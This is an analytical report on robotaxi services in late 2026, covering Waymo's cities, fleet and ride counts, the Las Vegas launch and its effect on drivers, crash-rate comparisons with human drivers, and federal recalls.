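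Waiting times and prices are easier for an outsider to check. They could request the same trip, such as Resorts World to the Luxor, in the Waymo, Zoox and Uber apps at the same moment, and repeat this on weekday mornings, Saturday nights and after a stadium event. A single comparison would be nearly useless because prices change with demand, and whether a fleet of 50 has a car nearby can change within a minute. They would also need a Waymo invitation.

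Repeat use would show whether people like the service after the novelty wears off, but it is hard to measure in a tourist city because a visitor who loved a ride may not return for two years. Residents' habits are better evidence, as is whether a visitor takes a second paid ride during the same stay. Uber's matching also makes use harder to interpret, because a customer who orders an UberX and gets a Motional car may not have wanted a robotaxi. For those trips, the share of people who switch to a human driver would be more informative than the number of rides.

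### What this means for taxi and ride-hail drivers

Nevada's taxi companies objected to Waymo's application in July, before any company had charged for a driverless ride in Las Vegas, so the business losses described in their petition are predictions. It isn't yet clear how much work the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers have lost to robotaxis, if any.

By a rough estimate, the effect by December was small. Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips, spread over the roughly 4,000 cars it had in May, come to about 18 trips per car per day. This rate is plausible because Zoox's reported 350,000 rides on the Strip in under a year imply at least 950 a day, or about 19 for each of its 50 cars. At 18 trips each, 125 robotaxis would provide about 2,250 trips a day. Las Vegas had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, according to Gioino, or about 105,000 arrivals a day. That is about two robotaxi trips for every 100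 arriving visitors, before counting any trips by residents.

The robotaxis are concentrated on the Strip, downtown and at the airport, so a driver who relies on short trips between casinos could lose a noticeable part of a night's work, while a driver in Henderson might lose none. Uber drivers depend for customers on a company that can now send those customers to a Zoox or Motional robotaxi instead.

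If the companies reached their limits, 7,100 robotaxis would provide nearly 128,000 trips a day at the same rate, more than one for every arriving visitor. Filling that many trips would probably require taking a large share of human drivers' passengers or lowering prices enough that people rode much more often. The taxi companies therefore have reason to be concerned about the next several years.

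Tourism makes this harder to measure. Las Vegas had at least 1.5 million fewer visitors in 2025 than the more than 40 million a year Waymo had cited, and by July 2026 the airport was reporting fewer passengers. Both signs of weaker tourism came before Zoox charged its first fare. A driver whose income fell in the spring of 2026 could have lost some trips to free Zoox rides, but the drop in visitors would be the more likely cause.

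Citywide taxi trip counts alone can't separate the effects of robotaxis and weaker tourism, because both would reduce trips. Comparing similar trips inside and outside the robotaxi areas, before and after each launch, would be more informative. Tourism would be the obvious explanation for a 5% drop everywhere. If trips fell by 5% in the suburbs and 15% on the Strip, robotaxis might account for part of the difference, though a bad year for tourism would also hit the Strip hardest. Airport data would provide a better test, because passenger numbers show how many potential customers arrived. A drop in taxi pickups per 1,000 passengers after September would therefore be harder to attribute to tourism.

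Drivers' earnings also need careful interpretation. If some drivers quit, those who remain may earn as much per hour as before even though there is less work overall. Results from Phoenix or San Francisco, where Waymo has operated for longer, would apply only partly to Las Vegas because it depends heavily on visitors.

The companies have said more about demand than about jobs. Waymo told the taxi companies that it served a different market. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said the Motional launch would give "more people the opportunity to experience this technology firsthand". He may be right about riders, and some tourists will take a robotaxi for fun when they would otherwise have walked. But he didn't address what the launch would mean for people who drive for Uber. Robotaxi companies create some local work, such as the jobs Tesla was advertising, but there is no particular reason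 to expect those jobs to go to the drivers who lose fares.

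## How many cities and vehicles Waymo now has

In early December 2026, Waymo was carrying public riders in driverless cars in 15 US metropolitan areas. The newest figures, from early November, show about 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 trips a week.

The table lists the areas in the order they opened. Most of the fleet and area figures come from a September 1 Bloomberg table reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). "Since enlarged" means that Waymo added territory starting in late October but published no new total.

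| Metropolitan area | First public riders | Access | App | Cars in September | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | Open | Waymo | More than 500 | More than 350 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Before June 2024 | Open since June 2024 | Waymo | More than 1,200 | More than 330, since enlarged |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | Open since November 2024 | Waymo | More than 900 | More than 120, since enlarged |
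| Austin | 2025 | Open | Uber | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | Open | Uber | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | January 2026 | Open | Waymo | More than 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | February 24, 2026 | Open since August 4 | Waymo | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | February 24, 2026 | Open since August 20 | Waymo | More than 50 | 50 |
| Orlando | February 24, 2026 | Open | Waymo | More than 50 | 60, since enlarged |
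| San Antonio | February 24, 2026 | Open since October 14 | Waymo | Dozens | More than 60 |
| Nashville | Probably April 2026 | Open | Waymo or Lyft | More than 100 | 50 to 60, since enlarged |
| Denver | September 1, 2026 | Probably still by invitation | Waymo | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | September 1, 2026 | Open since October 14 | Waymo | Dozens | About 90 after enlargement |
| Tampa | September 1, 2026 | Open since October 14 | Waymo | Dozens | Nearly 50 |
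| Las Vegas | September 14, 2026 | Probably still by invitation | Waymo | A few dozen | 24 |

Hawkins dated the Phoenix ride-hailing service to 2020. Waymo (2024) reported that it started commercial service in Los Angeles in March 2024 and ended its San Francisco waitlist in June 2024, and techyes reported that Los Angeles opened to everyone that November. Korosec (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* that service opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24.

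Waymo's list for riders, *Where you can go*, is the best source for current access, but it isn't always up to date. In November, it listed Waymo as still "gradually adding riders" in Denver and Las Vegas, but it had the same wording for Houston, nearly three months after Waymo opened the service there to everyone. It also listed Phoenix at 315 square miles, although *Waymo Expands into East Valley with 55-Square-Mile Addition* had reported a total of more than 350.

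### Why the counts differ

Waymo's own count of 15 metropolitan areas can be reconstructed from its openings. In early February 2026 it served six: Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Four more opened on February 24, making ten, the number in Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*. Nashville was the eleventh. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on September 1, and Las Vegas was the fifteenth.

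Herger counted 15 cities on September 1, in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, and 16 when Las Vegas opened. The extra city is San José, which Waymo treats as part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Herger wrote that the 14 cities were "actually 15, including San José". On the same day, Herger also wrote that Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas, directly above the table that lists 14. The 13 is probably a mistake.

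By October 20, Herger was again counting 15 cities (*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Waymo hadn't left any city in the meantime, so Herger had most likely stopped counting San José separately. Hong (2026) also counted 15 on October 30 (*Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Quartz included Nashville among Waymo's 11 existing cities in July, and Waymo was already carrying riders there through its own app. Popa's article about the September openings mentioned that Nashville "went live on the Lyft app" days before September 1, which could easily be mistaken for the opening of another new city. The Lyft launch gave customers a second way to order a Waymo and did not change the number of cities.

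The exact date of Nashville's first public rides is less certain. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site and therefore a weak source, put it in April. That fits with Waymo's growth from 10 areas in late February to the 11 that Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* (2026) reported on May 13.

Even when sources agree on a count, it can include cities at different stages. On July 8, Waymo wrote of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and hail a car. It had 11 cities then, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still open only to invited riders, so at most eight fit that description. By December, 13 of its 15 cities probably did.

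### Cities, territory and cars

Las Vegas and Phoenix each count as one city, but the Phoenix service area is almost 15 times as large as the one in Las Vegas, and the Bay Area's is at least 13 times as large. Miami Herald's *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay* reported that the Bay Area service area passed 330 square miles in May, when Waymo added about 60 square miles in San José's Willow Glen and Vista Park neighborhoods and in nearby Campbell and Cupertino. That addition was two and a half times the size of the Las Vegas service area but did not increase Waymo's count of cities.

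The October expansion was larger still. On October 27, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles over the following week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described some of the changes:

- In Los Angeles, the area now runs down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance.
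- In Nashville, it extends farther south and includes the zoo.
- In Orlando, coverage on the east side nearly doubled, and there is more service downtown.

In the Bay Area, Waymo added places in the south, including a connection to the regional BART trains at Berryessa Station in San José.

Waymo didn't say how much of the total went to each area. If The Korea Daily's figures are right, San Diego's extension to La Jolla accounts for about 40 square miles, which leaves roughly 210 for the other four areas. In that one week, Waymo added more territory in places it already served than it did by opening Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas, which started with about 184 square miles combined.

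The table's figures add up to about 1,860 square miles after the October expansion. Many of them are rounded, but the subtotal for the 11 older cities agrees with the "over 1,400" that Electrek reported in May. Las Vegas, one of the 15 cities, has a little over 1% of the total area.

Service area is also an imperfect measure, because Waymo has far more cars per square mile in some cities than in others. In September, Los Angeles had more than 900 cars in about 120 square miles, or seven or eight per square mile. Phoenix had more than 500 in 350 square miles, or fewer than two per square mile. A large service area with few cars may mean long waits, or it may reflect lower demand in spread-out suburbs.

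The Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had at least 2,600 cars, more than two-thirds of Waymo's national fleet. The four cities that opened in September had only dozens each, so their launches barely changed the size of Waymo's business that month.

### How many cars

Waymo's fleet appears to have stayed at about 4,000 vehicles from May to November. Alvarez reported about 4,000 in May, citing US safety filings. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, gave 4,000 on October 19, and Herger gave 4,000 to 4,500 a day later. Sacra, an investment research site, gave about 4,000 on November 4, but its count of 14 cities was out of date by then, so its other figures may also be from before November.

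Electrek's May article put Waymo's fleet at roughly 3,000 cars, but Waymo had given that number earlier in the year. The safety filings are better evidence of the fleet's size in May, although they may include cars that weren't yet carrying passengers.

The fleet probably grew in those six months, since Waymo opened four cities and was adding Ojai vans. Rounding could hide a few hundred extra cars, and some of the new vans may have replaced older Jaguars. Bloomberg's city figures add up to at least 3,600 cars, not counting the four cities where it reported "dozens", and Herger put the total at 3,800 or more.

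Waymo plans to grow much faster. According to DiMauro, it wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and will use some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October to pay for them. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. There is no sign yet that Waymo is close to that goal, which would require adding about 4,000 cars in a little over ten weeks, as many as it had put on the road in its whole history.

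### How many rides

Waymo's weekly rides have risen quickly, though not steadily. Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* (2025) reported 250,000 a week in June 2025, five times the figure a year earlier. Sacra put the number at 450,000 by December 2025. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* claimed more than 400,000 across six areas in February 2026. The newest national figure is Sacra's "more than 500,000" for November 4, the same figure Axios reported in August.

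California's data is more precise because companies must report their rides to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than in September 2025. The weekly average was only about 8% above the previous peak in April because rides fell during the summer, when Waymo had paused its freeway trips.

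Herger estimated that Waymo was giving around 4 million rides a month nationally, or more than 900,000 a week. Herger based this on 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars. But state data shows an average of about 1.4 million rides a month for all of California, including Los Angeles, in the second and third quarters. Herger almost certainly used the statewide number for the Bay Area alone.

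California had about 55% of Waymo's cars in September. Repeating Herger's calculation with that share gives roughly 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week. Using September's record gives closer to 650,000 a week. Both estimates are probably a little high, because they assume that cars in newer cities, some of which are open only to invited riders, are as busy as those in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo therefore probably provided between 500,000 and 650,000 rides a week in the fall, more than half of them in California.

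Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggested that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that Waymo may have been spreading them less efficiently while freeway service returned. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a fleet growing faster than demand would be a problem for a company that wants five times as many cars.

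### The outdated total of 20 million

Waymo usually puts its all-time total at "more than 20 million" trips. It announced that figure in February, after giving 15 million rides in 2025 alone. Electrek used it in May, Alvarez in July and Popa in September.

The figure is still true, but it is far too low as an estimate for December. Between early February and early December, Waymo would have added about 17 million rides at 400,000 a week, or more than 21 million at 500,000 a week. The total by December was probably around 40 million, about twice the number in most articles.

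### The target of a million rides a week

Waymo will probably miss its goal of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Even if it now provides 650,000 a week, the high estimate, it would have to increase that by more than half in about three months. Waymo took from June 2025 to 2026 to get from 250,000 to 500,000.

At the recent average of about 18 rides per car per day, the planned 8,000 cars would provide about a million rides a week, which matches Waymo's goal. Waymo may have planned the two together, in which case a delay in adding cars would also delay the rides. It could make some of the increase by carrying passengers on more of the miles its cars now drive empty, but that depends on finding riders along those routes.

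FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expects Waymo or Alphabet to report about 650,000 weekly rides in early 2027. It also noted that the companies had not released a new official number in a long time. Companies tend to announce good milestones promptly, so the gap is a weak sign that growth was slower than Waymo had hoped.

Money is less likely to hold Waymo back in the short term. Besides the loan, it raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion. But the business is expensive to run. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, Hong reported. Those figures also include other companies.

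### More US cities

Hong reported that Waymo listed 15 more US cities as "up next". Waymo's June list of current and future locations shows which they are:

- **West:** Sacramento, Portland and Seattle
- **Midwest:** Chicago, Detroit, Minneapolis and St. Louis
- **South:** Charlotte and New Orleans
- **Northeast and Mid-Atlantic:** Baltimore, Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Washington, DC

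Waymo's "up next" list doesn't set opening dates. Sacramento has a clear advantage because California's August approval covers passenger service there. Many of the other cities have snowy winters, so Waymo's experience in Denver over the next few months could affect how soon service starts there.

In February, Waymo said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. Hong described this as a plan to expand into those cities during the year, a stronger commitment than Waymo's wording. Waymo opened nine new areas between that announcement and early December, all in the United States.

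### London and other cities abroad

London was supposed to be Waymo's first city outside the United States. Popa reported that Waymo planned to start a passenger pilot there in April 2026 and commercial service in September. Waymo missed the September date because it lacked the necessary approvals.

A company needs three approvals to sell driverless rides in London. The Vehicle Certification Agency must list the vehicle as safe to drive itself. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency must then issue a permit for automated passenger services, and Transport for London must consent within six weeks of a formal request. None of these steps was complete in late August, and no company had permission to sell driverless rides there on September 15.

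Wayve, a British competitor, is also waiting. It received 15 private hire licenses in August, but they cover only rides with a safety driver. Christina Calderato, the strategy director at Transport for London, said in July that she did not think "we are in a rush" to publish the guidelines.

Waymo still hadn't opened in London by the end of October, when Hong wrote that it had yet to expand overseas. It is unclear whether any of the three approvals came through in November. An opening in 2026 looks unlikely, since Waymo would need all three approvals and would normally start with a small group of invited riders.

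Waymo's other plans abroad are at an earlier stage:

- **Munich:** AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that Waymo would begin mapping streets within weeks and test with specialist drivers at the wheel.
- **Toronto:** Waymo hopes to welcome its first riders in 2028.
- **Madrid:** Waymo is preparing a service for the region but has given no opening date.
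- **Tokyo and Singapore:** Waymo has announced plans for both, but there is no clear date for public rides in either.

Herger's October list of planned countries also included France, the Netherlands, South Korea and Switzerland. Waymo is allowing at least a year for Toronto, and possibly more than two, which suggests how long these projects can take. In Las Vegas, it began carrying public riders about ten months after announcing its plans, but Nevada had settled its main rules years before.

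## What the crash statistics show

A growing fleet will have more crashes even if every car drives as safely as before. In October, Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet expanded, but that crashes per mile had fallen and most were minor. A fair test therefore compares Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar streets.

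### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash counts from its own reports to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency. Since 2021, the agency's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, told the agency in an April letter that this was the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles (IIHS, 2026).

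The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish theirs.

Many of the reported collisions are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. It includes these crashes regardless of who was at fault and counts injuries to people both inside and outside the Waymo.

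The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because human crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% go unreported, so 68 crashes in police records become 100 in the benchmark. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries in this way.

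The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, for both Waymo and human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them. Nationally in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make it look much worse than it is.

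### The September 2026 results

On September 24, 2026, Waymo released results through June covering 271.3 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reported 841 (82%) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The unrounded reduction is 82.12%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes and Waymo had 183. Per million miles, that is about 3.8 for people and 0.7 for Waymo. The other results work the same way:

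| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
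| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo draws its confidence intervals as bars on charts. The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation, a standard way to estimate how much a count could vary by chance. They don't account for error in the human benchmark.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on a count of three crashes. A fourth would have lowered the reduction to 93%, and a fifth to 91%. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report by publication.

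Some articles give the reduction in serious crashes as 94%, which was correct in June. Waymo reported 92% in March 2026, with data through December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% in June, with data through March. Each release includes all the earlier miles. The June percentage and the 47 fewer crashes reported with it also imply three serious crashes, so the figure later rose to 95% because Waymo drove more miles without another serious crash in the count. That is good news, but too little evidence to show that the software improved.

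Waymo also claimed in its September post that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per crash. This estimate depends heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 crashes to about 697, and Waymo would have had 514 fewer crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 74%. That probably understates the reduction, because Waymo has to report alleged injuries that the police might never have heard about.

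Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The advantage is smaller for rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. Software can keep a car from running red lights, but it can do much less to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

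### Peer-reviewed and insurance studies

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) made Waymo's first comparison of this kind, using 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or only about three crashes in total. The later journal version reported a rate 80% below the human benchmark for injury crashes and 55% below it for crashes reported to the police.

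*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and also found the largest reduction at intersections. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published both studies after peer review. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures, but the journal's reviewers did not check those figures.

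Third-party insurance claims are for harm to someone other than the policyholder, so they reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million Waymo miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims.

A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the follow-up's counts as nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92%. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving newer cars, which often have features such as automatic braking, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

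Waymo employees wrote the crash studies, and at least three of the first Swiss Re study's six authors also worked at Waymo. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash, so others can repeat the calculation. Leaving out an injury crash would also violate a federal order.

### What independent researchers found

Researchers outside Waymo have also found lower crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study from July, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The reports include many collisions that people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads met that standard.

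Waymo had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own result. The 68% figure may be too low, because IIHS compared Waymo crashes that a human driver should have reported with crashes that human drivers did report, and it estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported.

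The study also found that Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, and were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower. The second figure is evidence against the suspicion that Waymos get hit more often because they brake abruptly, though some may still brake harder than they should.

The city results are less consistent. IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, which could explain much of the gap, but the San Francisco result also depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark.

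Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95. As a result, San Francisco accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 crashes expected with human drivers. If that benchmark is too high, the overall reduction is overstated. But the main finding doesn't depend on San Francisco, because the reduction in the other four cities is still about 73%.

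*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes in federal reports from several driverless-car companies with those in a national sample of police-reported crashes, so it doesn't need mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. This agrees with Waymo's results by crash type, though a comparison of shares can't show who crashes more often.

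Jang used an AI model to classify the companies' own written descriptions. The model recognized only seven of the 26 cases in which the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The companies' wording seems to influence which vehicle a reader thinks struck the other, so Jang used the damage records to analyze rear-end crashes.

IIHS also relied on the companies' crash descriptions and Waymo's mileage figures. Its work is independent in that outsiders chose the method and judged the crashes, but nobody has checked the raw data against separate measurements. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warned that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

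### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, a benchmark that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would crash less often, so beating the average doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than that driver. Waymo replies that a comparison with the average shows how its cars affect safety on today's roads, where some drivers are impaired. That is a sensible standard for a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would rather know how Waymo compares with professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage.

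Weighting the benchmark by area corrects for much of the difference in roads and conditions between Waymo's driving and people's, but not all of it. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for that because the mileage data are annual averages. If its cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and makes Waymo look worse than it should, while a smaller share would have the opposite effect.

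Freeways need a separate benchmark because people usually have fewer crashes per mile there than on city streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, provides one. But the September results compare crashes only on surface streets, so they are not evidence that Waymo is safer than people on freeways.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but a Waymo is often empty. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a rider, and Jang estimated that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's sample, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between driverless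 cars and human drivers.

If every Waymo that crashed had been carrying passengers, and injuries had become more common in the proportion Jang found, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have risen to roughly 285, still about 72% below the human benchmark. Waymo also points out that airbags can deploy in an empty car, and its airbag results show the same 82% reduction. Empty cars are a good reason to treat the injury figure with caution, but they don't explain most of the reduction.

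Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records usually don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. A crash counts if another driver hits a Waymo stopped in a lane, but not if two drivers swerve around the Waymo and hit each other. The figures also leave out problems that aren't crashes, such as blocking an ambulance.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison between Waymo and human drivers. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles at the national rate. Waymo acknowledges it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

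Waymo also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the software could prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the test itself, and a simulation can't include everything that might go wrong on a real street.

### Do the results carry over to the new cities?

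The September results include no driving in Denver, San Diego, Tampa or Las Vegas. They also end about a month after Waymo announced the first public rides in the Ojai, so nearly all the miles must come from the older Jaguar. The Ojai's sensors may well be better, but these figures don't measure the difference.

Austin and Atlanta are the best evidence that Waymo's safety benefit can extend to new cities. Waymo opened to the public in both in 2025, after years of service in Phoenix. Its injury crash rates were 84% below the human benchmark in Austin and 87% below in Atlanta. In Atlanta, it had about seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56. Allowing for chance, the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

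Given that record, Waymo will probably also have fewer injury crashes in the new cities than human drivers there. This seems most certain in San Diego and Tampa, where the weather and roads are much like those in places where Waymo already drives. It is less certain in Denver because Waymo says that neither its results nor its human benchmarks include appreciable snowfall. The difficulty on the Las Vegas Strip is the crowds, especially late at night.

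Jang's insurance paper shows how hard it is to predict a new city's crash rate. It used 648 Waymo crashes of all severities from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and measured how closely other cities resembled them in features such as road layout, population and past crashes. Denver was most similar to Austin and Phoenix. Before any local driving, the paper's model predicted 0.98 crashes per million miles in Denver, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 3.94.

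The top of that interval is almost 20 times the bottom. The Denver prediction of 0.98 also looks much too low to be a sensible forecast, because the four cities averaged 5.59 crashes per million miles on the same measure. The model estimates a separate effect for each software version, and the version involved in most of the crashes had a rate about six times the model's baseline. The Denver prediction seems to leave that effect out, which is probably why it is so low. The width of the interval is still a useful warning about uncertainty.

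Jang's figure for Austin, 10.15 crashes per million miles, is probably too high. Jang divided Waymo's mileage among the cities using their shares of all miles driven through 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. But Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove more than 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. This method underestimates mileage in cities where service is growing quickly, so it would also overstate crash rates in Denver or Las Vegas.

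The paper has little evidence about the Ojai's sixth-generation equipment. Few of the crash reports involve it, so the model relies mostly on data from the older system.

### How much driving a new city needs

A new city's own record will be hard to interpret at first. At the human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a driver would sometimes have only one crash, or none, through luck. The Poisson formula gives the chance:

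- No crashes in a million miles: about 2.2%
- Exactly one: about 8.5%
- One or none: about 11%

One injury crash in Waymo's first million miles in Las Vegas would be encouraging but not convincing. At Waymo's own average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, one or none would happen about 85% of the time. But at the human average, the same result would still happen 11% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

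Two million miles would be much more informative. At the human rate, a fleet would average 7.6 injury crashes over that distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 2%.

These calculations use the average benchmark for five cities, and the right one for a new city could be very different. One crash or none in a million miles would happen by chance about 42% of the time at Phoenix's human rate of 1.95 crashes per million miles, but about 1% of the time at San Francisco's rate of 6.71. A fair test in Las Vegas would need a benchmark for the streets around the Strip, since an average for all of Clark County would include many miles of quiet suburban roads. Nevada's required crash reports won't be enough for that test because they don't have to include mileage.

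A small fleet also accumulates miles slowly. In March, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 for each of the 3,000 cars it had reported earlier in the year. At that rate, 50 cars in Las Vegas would need about 15 weeks to drive a million miles. The service was less than 12 weeks old on December 5, so it had probably not reached a million miles unless its fleet had grown.

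Serious injuries will take far longer to assess. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one in nearly 5 million miles. Fifty cars would need almost a year and a half to drive that far, and even then they would be quite likely to have no such crashes by chance.

Waymo adds a city to its charts only once it has driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison. Service in Atlanta began in 2025, and the city first appeared in the June 2026 release. Miami, where service began in January 2026, was still not included in September. On that timetable, Waymo is unlikely to publish separate results for the four new cities before the second half of 2027.

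## What regulators and incident reports have found

Crash statistics leave out most of the behavior that regulators have complained about. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, passes a stopped school bus or drives into a construction zone but hits nothing, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not count the incident.

NHTSA investigates suspected defects in vehicles, and Waymo has filed at least four recalls since May 2025. Waymo owns all its cars and usually fixes recalled ones with a software update, without sending them to a workshop. It had updated every affected car about three weeks before it filed one recall, and it did not suspend service. Campus Safety incorrectly wrote in *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) that this recall had "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road".

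The table lists the main federal cases. The vehicle numbers count cars that could have had the fault.

| Behavior | Known cases | Waymo's response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 25 that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded in 2025, and more since | Recall of 3,067 vehicles, software update in November 2025 | NHTSA is reviewing whether the update worked |
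| Entering freeway construction zones | 13 cars in April and May 2026, three more in November | Recall of 3,871 vehicles, software update in June 2026 | Waymo has paused driverless freeway trips nationwide |
| Driving into floodwater | One | Recall of 3,791 vehicles, limits on where and when they drive | Unclear whether Waymo has a final fix |
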